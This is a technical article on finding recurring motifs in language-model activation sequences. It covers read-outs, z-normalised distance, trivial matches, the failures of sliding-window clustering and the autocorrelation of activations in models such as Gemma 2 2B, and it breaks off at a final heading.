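# Time-series motif definitions and trivial matches in neural network activation sequences

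## What does it mean to look for a motif in a network's activations?

A time-series motif is a short pattern that recurs, at least approximately, within a longer sequence of measurements. It might be a heartbeat in an electrocardiogram or, in household electricity meter readings, the power an appliance draws each time it runs. Motif discovery means finding such patterns without knowing in advance what they look like. According to TSMD, a documentation site for motif-discovery methods, computer scientists first posed the problem for real-valued series in 2002. Most of the definitions proposed since then apply to any sequence of numbers, including a neural network's activations.

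A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector at every token, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed at that position so far. The vectors from one layer, taken in token order, form an activation sequence, which is a time series with one step per token. These vectors usually come from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's embedding (its vector before any layer has acted) and the outputs of all the layers up to that point. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

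### Why a repeat might matter

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks do what they do, rests on the hypothesis that "generalization arises from shared computation" (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). If a network handles new inputs by reusing computations it already has, that reuse should leave traces, and recurring stretches of activations are one place to look for them.

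*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a component inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, that becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active on explicit sums such as 36 + 59, but also in a table of astronomical measurements, where a start minute and a typical duration added up to the next entry, in a table of business costs, and in academic citations, where a journal's volume number plus the year before its founding gives the year of publication. When the researchers swapped the component for the one that handles 9 + 9, the year the model predicted for one citation changed from 1995 to 1998, so the component was doing the addition there too.

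They found those other contexts by reading examples on which a component they had already chosen was active. A motif search would instead start by finding stretches of the sequence that resemble one another, without anyone naming a computation beforehand. Somebody would then have to find out what the network was doing in those stretches.

Methods of this kind may be useful because human labels are a poor guide to what recurs inside a model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared pairs of variants of the same task, such as the same question in the active and the passive voice. For each variant they located a circuit, a subset of the network's connections that suffices to reproduce its behaviour. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. To address this, they grouped examples by internal similarity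 before looking for circuits, and they treat the resulting groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, still to be tested. A motif in an activation sequence should also be treated as a hypothesis. It may mark a reused computation, but similar activations can also have the much less interesting cause that the same sentence occurs twice in the text.

### The read-out

Most motif definitions assume one number per step, but each step of an activation sequence is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A researcher therefore has to choose a read-out, the quantity to take from each vector, before searching for motifs. A single entry of the vector, or a single neuron, is usually a bad choice because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Two other read-outs are more common.

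One is a projection. Choose a direction $v$ in the space of activations and record $p_t = v \cdot x_t$ at every token $t$, where $x_t$ is the activation vector. The other is the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items out of a long list:

$$f(x_t) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x_t + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W^{\text{dec}} f(x_t) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

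Here $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero, the rest are the strengths of the active features, and each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. About twenty features are active at a typical token. Researchers favour such features because many correspond to something a person can recognise.

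The shape of the time series being searched depends on how it is read out of the activations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break in text wrapped to a fixed width. A linear probe, which is a projection fitted to predict a known quantity, recovered this count with $R^2 = 0.985$. The probe's output is a sawtooth that climbs along each line and drops at the break. One feature in the paper is active only between about 35 and 55 characters, so on lines of 60 characters it gives a single bump per line. The paper also found a six-dimensional subspace that holds 95% of the variation in average activations across character counts. In that subspace, the sequence traces a twisting curve that starts again at every line break.

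All of these recur line by line, but they would behave quite differently under a search for short patterns. A few steps from the middle of the sawtooth's climb look like almost any other few steps of the climb. A few steps across the bump look only like other bumps. (There is a further nuisance: lines of equal width don't contain equal numbers of tokens, so the repeats come slightly stretched or squeezed.)

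Smoothness depends on the read-out as well. Bhalla and colleagues joined three passages, from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active features along the combined text. Features from an ordinary autoencoder changed almost token by token. Features from their own version, which is trained to keep them similar at adjacent tokens, held steady within each passage and switched at the boundaries. Both autoencoders were applied to the same activations, so some of the steadiness came from the training objective. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also describes ordinary concept features as often firing at scattered positions. However, according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the signal along a feature's direction outlasts the tokens at which the feature is active, so that signal can give a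 smoother series than the feature's strength does.

### Windows, distances and lags

The read-out is a sequence $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$. A window, called a "subsequence" in the motif literature, is a run of $m$ consecutive steps, where $m$ is the window length. A sequence of length $n$ has $n - m + 1$ windows, one for each possible starting position. The lag between two windows is the number of steps between their starts.

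To say that one window repeats another requires a distance. The plain choice is the Euclidean distance, $d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - y_i)^2}$, which compares two windows value by value. Its weakness is that two windows with the same shape count as far apart if one sits at a higher level. The standard remedy is to z-normalise: subtract each window's own mean, divide by its own standard deviation, and only then take the Euclidean distance. Yeh (2018), in *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, gives a formula that does this in one go:

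$$d_z(x, y) = \sqrt{2m\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i y_i - m\,\mu_x \mu_y}{m\,\sigma_x \sigma_y}\right)},$$

with $\mu$ for a window's mean and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. The fraction is just the correlation between the two windows. The distance is therefore 0 when they have exactly the same shape, and it reaches its maximum of $2\sqrt{m}$ when one is the other upside down.

UC Riverside's *Matrix Profile Tutorial Part2*, by the inventors of the search tool described below, states that essentially every dataset needs z-normalising. This is easy to accept for heartbeats from different patients but less clear for activations, because the level of a feature can carry information. Z-normalising discards that level, so a weak burst and a strong burst of the same shape become identical. It also fails when a feature is silent throughout a window, because the standard deviation there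 is zero and the formula divides by it.

Both distances extend to the whole activation vector if one sums over its entries as well as over the steps. Yeh warns that using all the dimensions of a high-dimensional series is "generally guaranteed to fail". In an illustration with a pattern planted in three parallel series, the search found the pattern when it used the best one or two series, but returned an effectively random location when it had to use all three. Yeh's warning concerns dimensions unrelated to the pattern, and a residual stream probably has many of those for any given pattern. A residual stream also differs from a set of sensors because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space (along with the weights that act on it) without changing what the model does. Such a rotation leaves plain Euclidean distance unchanged, but it can change the distance computed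 after z-normalising each entry separately, so the result would depend on axes that have no special meaning.

A different quantity measures how alike a sequence is to itself on average. The autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is the correlation between the sequence and a copy of it shifted by $\tau$ steps. For whole vectors, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

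$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation vector, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and mean squared length one, $T$ is the last token, and the average runs over many texts. At lag 0 it equals 1, and the speed at which it falls from there is a measure of how fast the activations change, which in the models they measured varies with the layer. Autocorrelation concerns the typical pair of positions at a given lag. A motif concerns particular places in one sequence.

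### Comparing every window with every other

A self-join compares each window of a sequence with all the others. The matrix profile is what remains if one keeps, for each window, only the distance to its nearest neighbour and the position of that neighbour. Take the ten numbers

2, 7, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 4, 9, 6

and let $m = 3$. There are eight windows and 28 pairs. The first window (2, 7, 3) and the last (4, 9, 6) have the same up-and-down shape at different levels. Their plain Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{4 + 4 + 9} \approx 4.12$. After z-normalising they become roughly (−0.93, 1.39, −0.46) and (−1.14, 1.30, −0.16), and the distance falls to 0.38. Doing the same for the other 27 pairs gives this table, in which the right-hand columns repeat the exercise with overlapping windows left out.

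| Start | Window | Nearest other window starts at | Distance | Nearest non-overlapping window starts at | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7, 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 7, 3, 4 | 7 | 1.97 | 7 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 or 5 | 0 | 7 or 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 or 5 | 0 | 7 or 8 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 or 4 | 0 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 4 | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 7, 4, 9 | 3, 4 or 5 | 1.90 | 3 or 4 | 1.90 |
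| 8 | 4, 9, 6 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |

Each distance column is a matrix profile, and the columns differ only in which windows can count as neighbours. When a window can match any other window, the lowest values belong to the steady climb from 3 to 7, whose windows are all the same straight line. When overlapping windows are excluded, the lowest values are at positions 1 and 8, on the shape that actually occurs twice.

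People read a matrix profile of real data in the same way. *Analyzing Motifs and Anomalies with STUMP*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library STUMPY, uses 75 days of half-hourly taxi passenger counts from New York, with one-day windows. The two lowest values lie exactly seven days apart, and the three highest peaks, which mark the days least like any other, fall on Columbus Day, the autumn clock change and Thanksgiving. The computing time for a self-join used to be an obstacle. In Yeh's example, a year of readings taken once a minute, with week-long windows, gives about 133 billion pairs. Comparing them naively would take an estimated 154 days, while Yeh's method needs 1.2 hours. An activation sequence of a few thousand tokens is much shorter than that year of readings.

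In real sequences, a window's closest match is usually the same window shifted by one step. Even after these trivial matches are excluded, there are several competing definitions of a repeat, from the single closest pair of windows to whole sets of occurrences, and they can pick out different stretches of the same sequence.

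## Why do a window's best matches lie right beside it?

Lin, Keogh and colleagues observed in *Finding Motifs in Time Series* (2002) that the best matches for almost any window start only one or two steps to its left or right. They called these trivial matches and argued that no definition of a motif should count them.

A window's best matches lie right beside it when each value in the series resembles the one before it. Euclidean distance compares the first value of one window with the first value of the other, the second with the second, and so on. When a window slides by one step, every shared value moves to a different position, so each value is compared with its neighbour, and the two windows are close only if neighbouring values are similar. People usually attribute these matches to overlap. *Optimal Time-Series Motifs* (Grabocka, Schilling and Schmidt-Thieme, 2015) argues that windows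 one step apart share all but one of their points, so any pattern must be about equally far from both. That conclusion is true of most measured series, but because their neighbouring values are similar, not because the windows overlap.

### From autocorrelation to distance

With $r$ for the correlation between two windows, Yeh's formula for the z-normalised distance becomes, after squaring,

$$d^2 = 2m(1 - r).$$

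Now let the second window start $k$ steps after the first. Then $r$ pairs each value with the value $k$ steps later, $m$ times over, which makes it an estimate of the sequence's autocorrelation $\rho(k)$. So

$$d^2 \approx 2m\,(1 - \rho(k)).$$

For windows of 32 steps the formula gives these distances:

| Autocorrelation at the lag | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
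| 0 | 8.0 |
| −1 | 11.3 |

The zero row is white noise, in which every value is independent of the others. Two windows one step apart share 31 of their 32 points, but the distance between them is typically 8, the same as between windows from opposite ends of the sequence. The sequence in the bottom row alternates between 1 and −1. Shifting a window by one step gives the worst possible match, and shifting it by two gives a perfect one.

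A single spike on a flat background behaves much like white noise. If the spike is in slot 10 of one window and slot 9 of the next, the two windows have a slightly negative correlation and a distance of 8.1. A sparse autoencoder feature active at a single isolated token would produce this pattern.

A window's best match is trivial when the series is smooth enough. In 4,000 steps of white noise, the best match is typically somewhere unrelated, at a distance of about 5.2, because the largest of some 4,000 chance correlations is about 0.57. Even with $\rho(1) = 0.5$, the neighbour is at a distance of 5.7, and some chance match elsewhere would usually be closer. Lin and colleagues' observation holds for "almost any" window because most recorded series are much smoother than either of these.

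### When the window is short

The approximation assumes that a window is a fair sample of the whole sequence. It breaks down when the window is short compared with the correlation time, the number of steps over which $\rho(k)$ stays well above zero. Most of the sequence's variation then lies between one window and another, and z-normalising removes it by subtracting each window's own mean. If $v$ is the share of the total variance that remains inside a typical window, a better estimate for small lags is

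$$d^2 \approx \frac{2m\,(1 - \rho(k))}{v}.$$

The correction can be large. Consider two sequences that both have $\rho(1) = 0.99$, again with 32-step windows. The first forms smooth bumps, and its autocorrelation falls off as $e^{-k^2/100}$ and nearly vanishes after 20 steps. About 55% of the variance remains inside a window, and the distance to the next window is about 1.1. The second wanders slowly and jaggedly, with $\rho(k) = 0.99^k$ and a correlation time of about 100 steps. Only 10% of the variance remains inside a window, and the distance is about 2.5, three times the value in the table. The neighbour is still far closer than a typical unrelated window. But a short window in a slowly wandering sequence is often little more than a slope, and slopes resemble one another even when they are far apart in the sequence, which matters for sequences with drift.

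Plain Euclidean distance needs no such correction. For a sequence whose total variance $\sigma^2$ is constant over time, the average squared distance at lag $k$ is exactly $2m\sigma^2(1 - \rho(k))$. The same formula holds for whole activation vectors under Cagnetta and Acevedo's scaling, with their $c_\ell(k)$ in place of $\rho(k)$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, if the autocorrelation is the same at every position in the text.

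A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step, has no fixed variance. Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* that if the steps have variance one, the expected squared distance between two windows of a random walk is the window length times the lag. This is because the two windows differ at each position by the sum of as many independent steps as the lag, and each step adds one to the expected squared difference. With 32-step windows, the typical distance is 5.7 at a lag of one step and 57 at a lag of 100. The distance therefore measures how much time separates two windows, although patterns in a random walk recur only by chance.

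### Three kinds of overcounting

Suppose a 50-step pattern occurs five times in a sequence, nearly identically each time, and is smooth enough that windows up to three steps apart count as matches. If the window length is 32, the raw count of matches for a window from the middle of one occurrence is 34, but the correct count is four, one for each of the other occurrences.

Six of the 34 matches are the window's own neighbours, three on each side. Such matches ruin a search for the closest pair in the sequence, because it will return a window and its own shifted copy. They also distort a search for the window with the most matches, though this is harder to see. Smooth stretches match more of their neighbours than jagged ones do, so they rank higher whether or not they ever recur.

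The other 28 come from the four genuine repeats, each of which matches at seven different offsets. Ignoring everything near the original window does nothing about these. Nor does the formal test that Lin and colleagues gave for a trivial match, under which a match counts if some window between the two is farther than the matching radius from the first. All seven offsets of a distant repeat pass that test. Grabocka and colleagues deal with the problem by counting an unbroken run of matching windows once. Bagnall, Hills and Lines (2014), in *Finding Motif Sets in Time Series*, keep one window from each run, the one with the smallest total distance to the other members of the set. (Which rule to use, and how wide an exclusion zone should be, is a question of its own.)

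A third kind of overcounting occurs when the search returns a ranked list. A 50-step pattern contains 19 different windows of 32 steps, and each of them recurs wherever the pattern does. The window that starts ten steps into the pattern can therefore rank second, behind the window that starts at the beginning, and the list then shows two motifs where the sequence has one. Lin and colleagues require each new motif to lie more than twice the matching radius $R$ from all earlier ones. This guarantees that no window belongs to two motifs, because a window within $R$ of both centres would put the centres within $2R$ of each other. But two windows cut from different parts of one pattern can have shapes different enough to satisfy the rule. In the extreme case of the isolated spike, moving it by a single slot is enough for any $R$ up to about 4.

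Denton, in *Density-based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences*, found the same problem with a pattern shorter than the window, a large value followed by a small one. The pattern appeared at several positions within the window, which produced several cluster centres. Denton then slid the centres against each other by up to half the window length and removed duplicates that matched.

Duplicate motif sets can also appear when their windows are not shifted copies of each other. Bagnall and colleagues searched household electricity readings using one-hour windows. After finding each set, they removed its members and their trivial matches from the data. The largest set consisted mostly of zeros, from hours when nothing was running. The second and third sets also showed an idle house, and were so similar to the first that the researchers disregarded them as well.

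### What happens when every window is clustered

One could look for the typical patterns in a sequence without this bookkeeping by cutting the sequence into all its overlapping windows, clustering them, and reading the cluster centres as the patterns. The standard method, k-means, looks for $k$ centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each window to its nearest centre. Researchers used window clustering widely, often to turn a series into a string of symbols before searching for rules such as "A is usually followed by B".

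In 2003 Keogh and Lin, who had both worked on the 2002 motif paper, reported with a colleague that this procedure is meaningless, in the sense that its output hardly depends on its input. They ran k-means several times from random starting points on one series, did the same on a very different series, and compared the resulting sets of centres. If the centres describe the data, two runs on the same series should agree much better than runs on different series, but they did not.

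Denton made the comparison stricter by taking the two sets of centres from the two halves of a series. The score is the distance between the centres from the two halves, divided by the distance between centres from different series. A score near 0 means that the centres are specific to their series, and a score near 1 means that they do not distinguish one series from another. Denton used four recordings (an electrocardiogram, an ocean buoy, a balloon and a glass furnace), with windows of eight values and four centres. The average score for k-means was 0.718. For the electrocardiogram against the furnace it was 1.17, so the centres from two halves of one series differed more than those from two unrelated series. Several of the electrocardiogram's centres had two equally high, sharp peaks side by side, a shape that occurs nowhere in the recording.

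Simon, Lee and Verleysen (2006), in *Unfolding preprocessing for meaningful time series clustering*, got a similar result with another clustering method, the self-organising map. They compared monthly sunspot counts since 1749, a chaotic system of equations and a random walk, using windows of three values. Increasing the number of centres from 5 to 100 didn't help to separate the three series, although more centres should have brought out finer differences.

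Part of the explanation applies to any sequence, even white noise, whose neighbouring windows are far apart. As the window slides along, every value of the sequence passes through every slot, apart from a few at the ends, so the average of all the windows is a flat line. The average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the same flat line. If one centre has a bump in its third slot, the others must, on average, dip there. The real patterns in a sequence need not satisfy this constraint.

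Trivial matches account for much of the rest. In a smooth sequence, each window is close to the next, so consecutive windows form a chain that k-means has to cut somewhere. Each cluster centre then averages a run of shifted copies, which blurs whatever shape they share. Alexeev and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how long the window is relative to the series, and they describe three ways the clustering can go wrong.

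Clustering short windows produces flat centres. Alexeev and colleagues clustered 100-day windows of the logarithm of Apple's share price over 10,590 trading days, and all ten centres were nearly horizontal lines. The centres showed the levels where the price had often been, but not how it typically moved. For a random walk, their theorem guarantees flat centres only when the window is much shorter than the cube root of the series length, which is about 22 days here. The 100-day windows were far longer, so the effect extends well beyond what they could prove. Z-normalising would prevent this particular failure because it removes the level from every window.

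When windows are long, clustering groups them by time. Squared distance in a random walk grows in proportion to the lag, so the best way on average to divide the windows into $k$ groups is to cut the series into $k$ consecutive pieces of equal length. One can therefore predict the clusters without looking at the data, and each cluster is one long run of trivial matches.

In the third failure, clustering produces sine waves. Alexeev and colleagues took a synthetic dataset of 30 short series, each 128 steps long, with shapes called cylinders, bells and funnels. They joined these into one series and clustered all its 128-step windows into three groups. All three centres were close to a sine wave, although none of the 30 examples looks like one. The joined series nearly repeats every 128 steps, so its windows are roughly rotated versions of one another, in which the values that drop off the front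 reappear at the back. No rotation fits better than any other, so k-means can settle on a different one each run, which explains why its results were so unstable. Idé (2006), in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, had already derived the sine waves in a related way. Alexeev and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a hidden symmetry of this kind lies behind every case of meaningless clustering.

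### Replies to the "meaningless" claim

Simon and colleagues blamed the correlation between successive values. When they plotted each window as a point, the points for all three of their series lay close to the diagonal, where all the values in a window are equal, so little distinguished one series from another. They instead built each window from values spaced further apart, $x_t, x_{t-\tau}, x_{t-2\tau}$ and so on, with $\tau$ large enough for the values to be nearly unrelated (55 months for the sunspots). They could then tell the series apart by clustering the windows.

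This spacing does not remove trivial matches. If such a window moves by one step, each of its values is still replaced by the value next to it in the series, so the relevant autocorrelation is still $\rho(1)$. Chen's conclusion from the results in *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* is compatible with this. Chen found that the spacing makes different series distinguishable but leaves the centres too smooth to resemble the data, and proposed restricting the clustering to the region of window space that the series visits.

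Denton instead dropped the assumption that every window belongs to a cluster. The method finds places where windows are more densely packed than those of a random walk would be, and treats the rest as noise. This improved the average score on the four recordings from 0.718 with k-means to 0.189. Density-based clustering with neither the random-walk correction nor the removal of shifted duplicates scored 0.390, and removing the duplicates alone lowered this to 0.228. Most of the improvement over the simplest version therefore came from no longer reporting one pattern at several offsets. The method could not distinguish the Standard and Poor's 500 stock index from a random walk, a limit that likely applies to any search of smooth data.

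Keogh later took a similar view. According to the subtitle of *Time Series Epenthesis*, by Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues, clustering a single stream "requires ignoring some data". Motif definitions already do this, since they leave most windows out of every motif.

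## Do activations change slowly enough for this to matter?

For a read-out with one number per token and a sequence of 4,000 steps, the trivial match between a 32-step window and its neighbour is closer than the best chance match (a distance of about 5.2) only if the lag-1 autocorrelation is above about 0.6. Whether activations reach that level depends on the layer and even more on the read-out.

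A transformer's design gives reasons to expect either fast or slow change. The residual stream at each token starts as that token's embedding, and neighbouring tokens are usually different words with little in common. The attention layers then add information from earlier tokens, which are almost the same for two neighbouring tokens. An activation is therefore the sum of a part that changes at every token and a part that may hardly change.

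### Whole activation vectors

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation $c_\ell(\tau)$ in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, using 500 passages for each layer. At the embedding, $c_\ell(\tau)$ essentially measures how often the same token, or one with a similar embedding, recurs at distance $\tau$. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation disappears within a few tokens. It increases with depth at every lag in all five models, although some of Pythia's curves cross. In the deepest layers, the curves flatten into a tail that spans the whole passage.

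The flat tail looks like very slow change, but a control experiment showed that it isn't change at all. The researchers shuffled the token positions within each passage, which destroys any order in time. The autocorrelation then stopped falling with the lag and sat on a plateau, and the plateau was still higher in deeper layers. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Take a passage of $T$ vectors with average $m$, and let $v$ be their mean squared distance from $m$. Two vectors from different positions then have an average dot product of

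$$\|m\|^2 - \frac{v}{T-1}.$$

The second term is below 0.01 here, so the plateau is just the squared length of the passage's average activation, $m$. For example, a passage of legal prose and a passage of computer code might differ by a constant offset at every token. When the researchers subtracted $m$ from each passage, the plateau vanished. The remaining autocorrelation, summed over all lags, grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off.

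Only this remainder matters for a motif search within one text, because subtracting one window from another cancels whatever both contain. If $c(k)$ is the autocorrelation at lag $k$ and $p$ is the plateau, the distance to a window $k$ steps away, as a fraction of the distance between unrelated windows of the same text, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - c(k)}{1 - p}}.$$

With $c(1) = 0.5$ and no plateau, the neighbour would be at 0.71 of the unrelated distance. With the same $c(1)$ and a plateau of 0.3, it would be at 0.85. So the deepest layers, which have the highest autocorrelation, need not have the closest neighbours. (If someone joins several texts into one sequence, the offset does matter, because it makes all the windows from one text resemble one another.)

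Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, took the Fourier transform of activations along short stories, which splits the sequence into slow and fast waves. About half of the signal was in the lowest tenth of the frequency range, meaning waves that take 20 tokens or more to complete a cycle. If the other half is spread evenly over the faster waves, the autocorrelation at lag 1 is roughly 0.44, and neighbouring windows are three quarters as far apart as unrelated ones. This autocorrelation may be an overestimate, because the slow half includes the story's average activation unless that was subtracted first.

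An autocorrelation of 0.44 would be too low to produce trivial matches in a series with one number per step. It is high enough in a series of vectors because chance matches are much weaker when windows have to agree in many directions at once. If the activations varied in only 20 independent directions, the best chance correlation among 4,000 windows of 32 steps would be about 0.14, compared with 0.57 for single numbers. On a scale where unrelated windows are 8 apart, the best chance match would be 7.4 away and the neighbouring window 6.0 away. Neighbouring windows therefore differ noticeably, but they are still likely to be the closest matches unless the text repeats itself.

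### What "80% explained by context" means

Lubana and colleagues also report that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation. This doesn't imply that an activation closely resembles the ones just before it.

The figure comes from projecting each activation onto the space spanned by the 500 activations before it, which measures how well a weighted sum of those 500 vectors can reproduce the current one. If a sequence cycles through three perpendicular vectors, each vector equals the one three steps earlier, so the context explains 100% of it even though adjacent vectors have zero cosine similarity. Similarly, most of the explained variance of an activation at the word "and" could come from other occurrences of "and" hundreds of tokens back.

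The number of vectors also inflates the 80% figure. Five hundred vectors can span 500 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, so they would explain about 22% of a vector pointing in a random direction. They would explain more of an unrelated real activation, since activations favour some directions over others. The 80% is good evidence for the paper's claim that activations at different positions are not independent, although ordinary sparse autoencoders implicitly assume they are, but we can infer little from it about how similar neighbouring activations are.

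### Where the slow part comes from

Cagnetta and Acevedo argue that the slow part is information inferred from the text, such as its topic, which the network keeps encoding while it remains relevant. They could check this in detail only on artificial data, using a five-layer transformer trained on 32-token sentences. Each sentence was generated from a tree in which one hidden symbol expands into two, and each of those into two more, for five rounds. A hidden symbol just above the tokens generates two of them, and one further up generates four, eight or sixteen.

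The network encoded and retained these hidden symbols. In its third layer, the symbol that governs tokens 1 to 4 accounted for 99% of the activation's variance at token 4. Its share then fell to 70%, 36% and 16% over the next three tokens. At token 8 the network dropped it, and the symbol governing tokens 1 to 8 accounted for 83% of the variance. The autocorrelation in that layer falls in matching steps, by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8.

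If language models do something similar with real text, neighbouring windows would be similar within a phrase or a scene and then suddenly much less similar at its end. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, found the same pattern of stable periods separated by abrupt changes in the deeper layers of a small network of a different kind, also trained on a toy language.

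By the transformer's last layer, most of the persistent symbols were gone, and at many positions the activation mainly encoded the next token. At token 31, the next token accounted for 31% of the variance and the current one for 7%. Lubana and colleagues saw something comparable in a real model, using a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a novel remainder. The predictable part dominated in the middle layers, but the novel part dominated when they trained the method on activations at about 80% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B. These results may be compatible with the growth of autocorrelation with depth, because much of that growth comes from the constant offset.

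### Sparse autoencoder features

For real text, Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for the hidden symbols. They defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. Among the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence was 1.1 tokens in the first layer and rose to 1.8 in later layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each passage, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 in every layer, so most of the rise depends on the order of the tokens.

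The average does rise, but 1.8 tokens is still very short. Features sometimes drop out for one token and then return, because the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero. Ignoring these one-token gaps lengthens the average by 10 to 44%, depending on the layer, but it stays below three tokens in this model. Some features in the deeper layers stay active for tens of tokens, though fewer than 1% of features in any layer average more than 25.

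Persistence translates directly into autocorrelation. If a feature is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, in runs of average length $\psi$, its on-off series has

$$\rho(1) = 1 - \frac{1}{\psi(1-f)}.$$

The features in this sample were active on 3 to 7% of tokens on average. With $f = 0.05$, runs of 1.1 tokens give an autocorrelation of 0.04, and runs of 1.8 tokens give 0.42. For 32-token windows, the distance to the neighbouring window is then 7.8 and 6.1 respectively, compared with 8 for unrelated windows. In such a series, a window's best match is almost never its neighbour.

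A window's closest match is usually elsewhere in the sequence and not very informative. After z-normalising, any two windows in which the feature is active exactly once, at the same position, are at distance zero. Windows with no activity are also common, and they have no z-normalised distance. If runs of 1.8 tokens start and stop at random, about 38% of 32-token windows contain no activity. The features measured were the most active in each layer, so the typical feature would be inactive even more often.

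Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence and total autocorrelation have a correlation of 0.86, or 0.94 after the passage averages are removed. This is weak evidence that persistent features carry the slow part of the activations, because both measures generally rise with depth, as many other things do. An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers took the longest runs of the most persistent features, removed one feature's direction from the activations during a run, and measured how much the autocorrelation within the run fell. It fell by 3 to 4% in the Gemma models and by 12 to 13% in Pythia-160M. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist lowered it by less than 1%. The comparison was slightly uneven because the persistent features were also stronger. In Gemma 2 9B, they made up about four times as much of the activation's squared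 length as the comparison features.

The same experiment is also relevant to choosing between a feature's strength and the projection on its direction. The researchers repeated the measurement with reference tokens one to three places after the feature had switched off. If those tokens had no projection on the direction, removing it from the earlier tokens would make no difference. Removing it made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B, but in Qwen3-8B it still lowered the autocorrelation by about 4%, compared with 7% while the feature was active. How much of the projection remains after the feature switches off therefore varies by model.

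### Projections: a few slow directions among many fast ones

The projection of activations onto an arbitrary direction usually changes quickly from token to token. An exploratory experiment measured this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. A direction's timescale was the first lag at which the autocorrelation of the projection, after subtracting each document's mean, fell below a fixed threshold. The 90th percentile of the timescale was one token, both for 512 random directions and for the 256 leading principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

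Some directions change much more slowly, but finding them requires a search. A method that looks for combinations of coordinates that predict their own future values found directions with a 90th-percentile timescale of 17 tokens. Shuffling the tokens reduced this to 1 token. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total persistence, and the slowest had a timescale of 492 tokens, nearly half the length of a document. Random mixtures of the 31 had a median timescale of 25 tokens.

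Slow directions can exist even though every principal component is fast, because each component can contain a little slow signal under a lot of fast signal. The right combination of many components adds up the slow parts while the fast parts largely cancel. Slow directions therefore account for only a modest share of the activation vector's token-to-token variation. Most of the 31 slow directions seemed to track lasting properties of a web page, such as its register, subject, formatting or template, judging by the passages where their projections were extreme. This is a preliminary result from one model, one layer and one corpus, and web pages are full of that kind of boilerplate.

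A long timescale also does not guarantee trivial matches. Suppose a projection has a steady level throughout a passage plus independent noise at every token, each contributing half of the variance. Its autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag 1 and still about 0.5 at lag 100, so it counts as very slow under any threshold below 0.5. Yet the next window is no closer than any other window in the passage. Z-normalising removes the level from every window and leaves only the noise, so the distance to the neighbour is 8, as in white noise. A smooth series needs an autocorrelation close to 1 at lag 1, which cannot be inferred from its timescale in tokens. The example of a steady level plus noise is realistic, because the projections on the slow directions appeared to hold a steady level over long passages.

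A read-out can also follow its quantity almost perfectly and still jump, as the character-count probe by Gurnee and colleagues does. With 60-character lines and five characters per token, an ideal version of its sawtooth repeats every 12 tokens. For a line of $P$ tokens, the autocorrelation at lag 1 is $1 - 6/(P+1)$. This is only 0.54 for $P = 12$, because the single large drop outweighs the eleven small rises. The neighbouring window is at a distance of 5.4, but the window one line later matches exactly. With 30 tokens per line, the autocorrelation is 0.81 and the neighbouring window is at a distance of 3.5. Real lines vary in token count, so the next line matches less well and the neighbouring window may be the closest.

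### The speed is not constant

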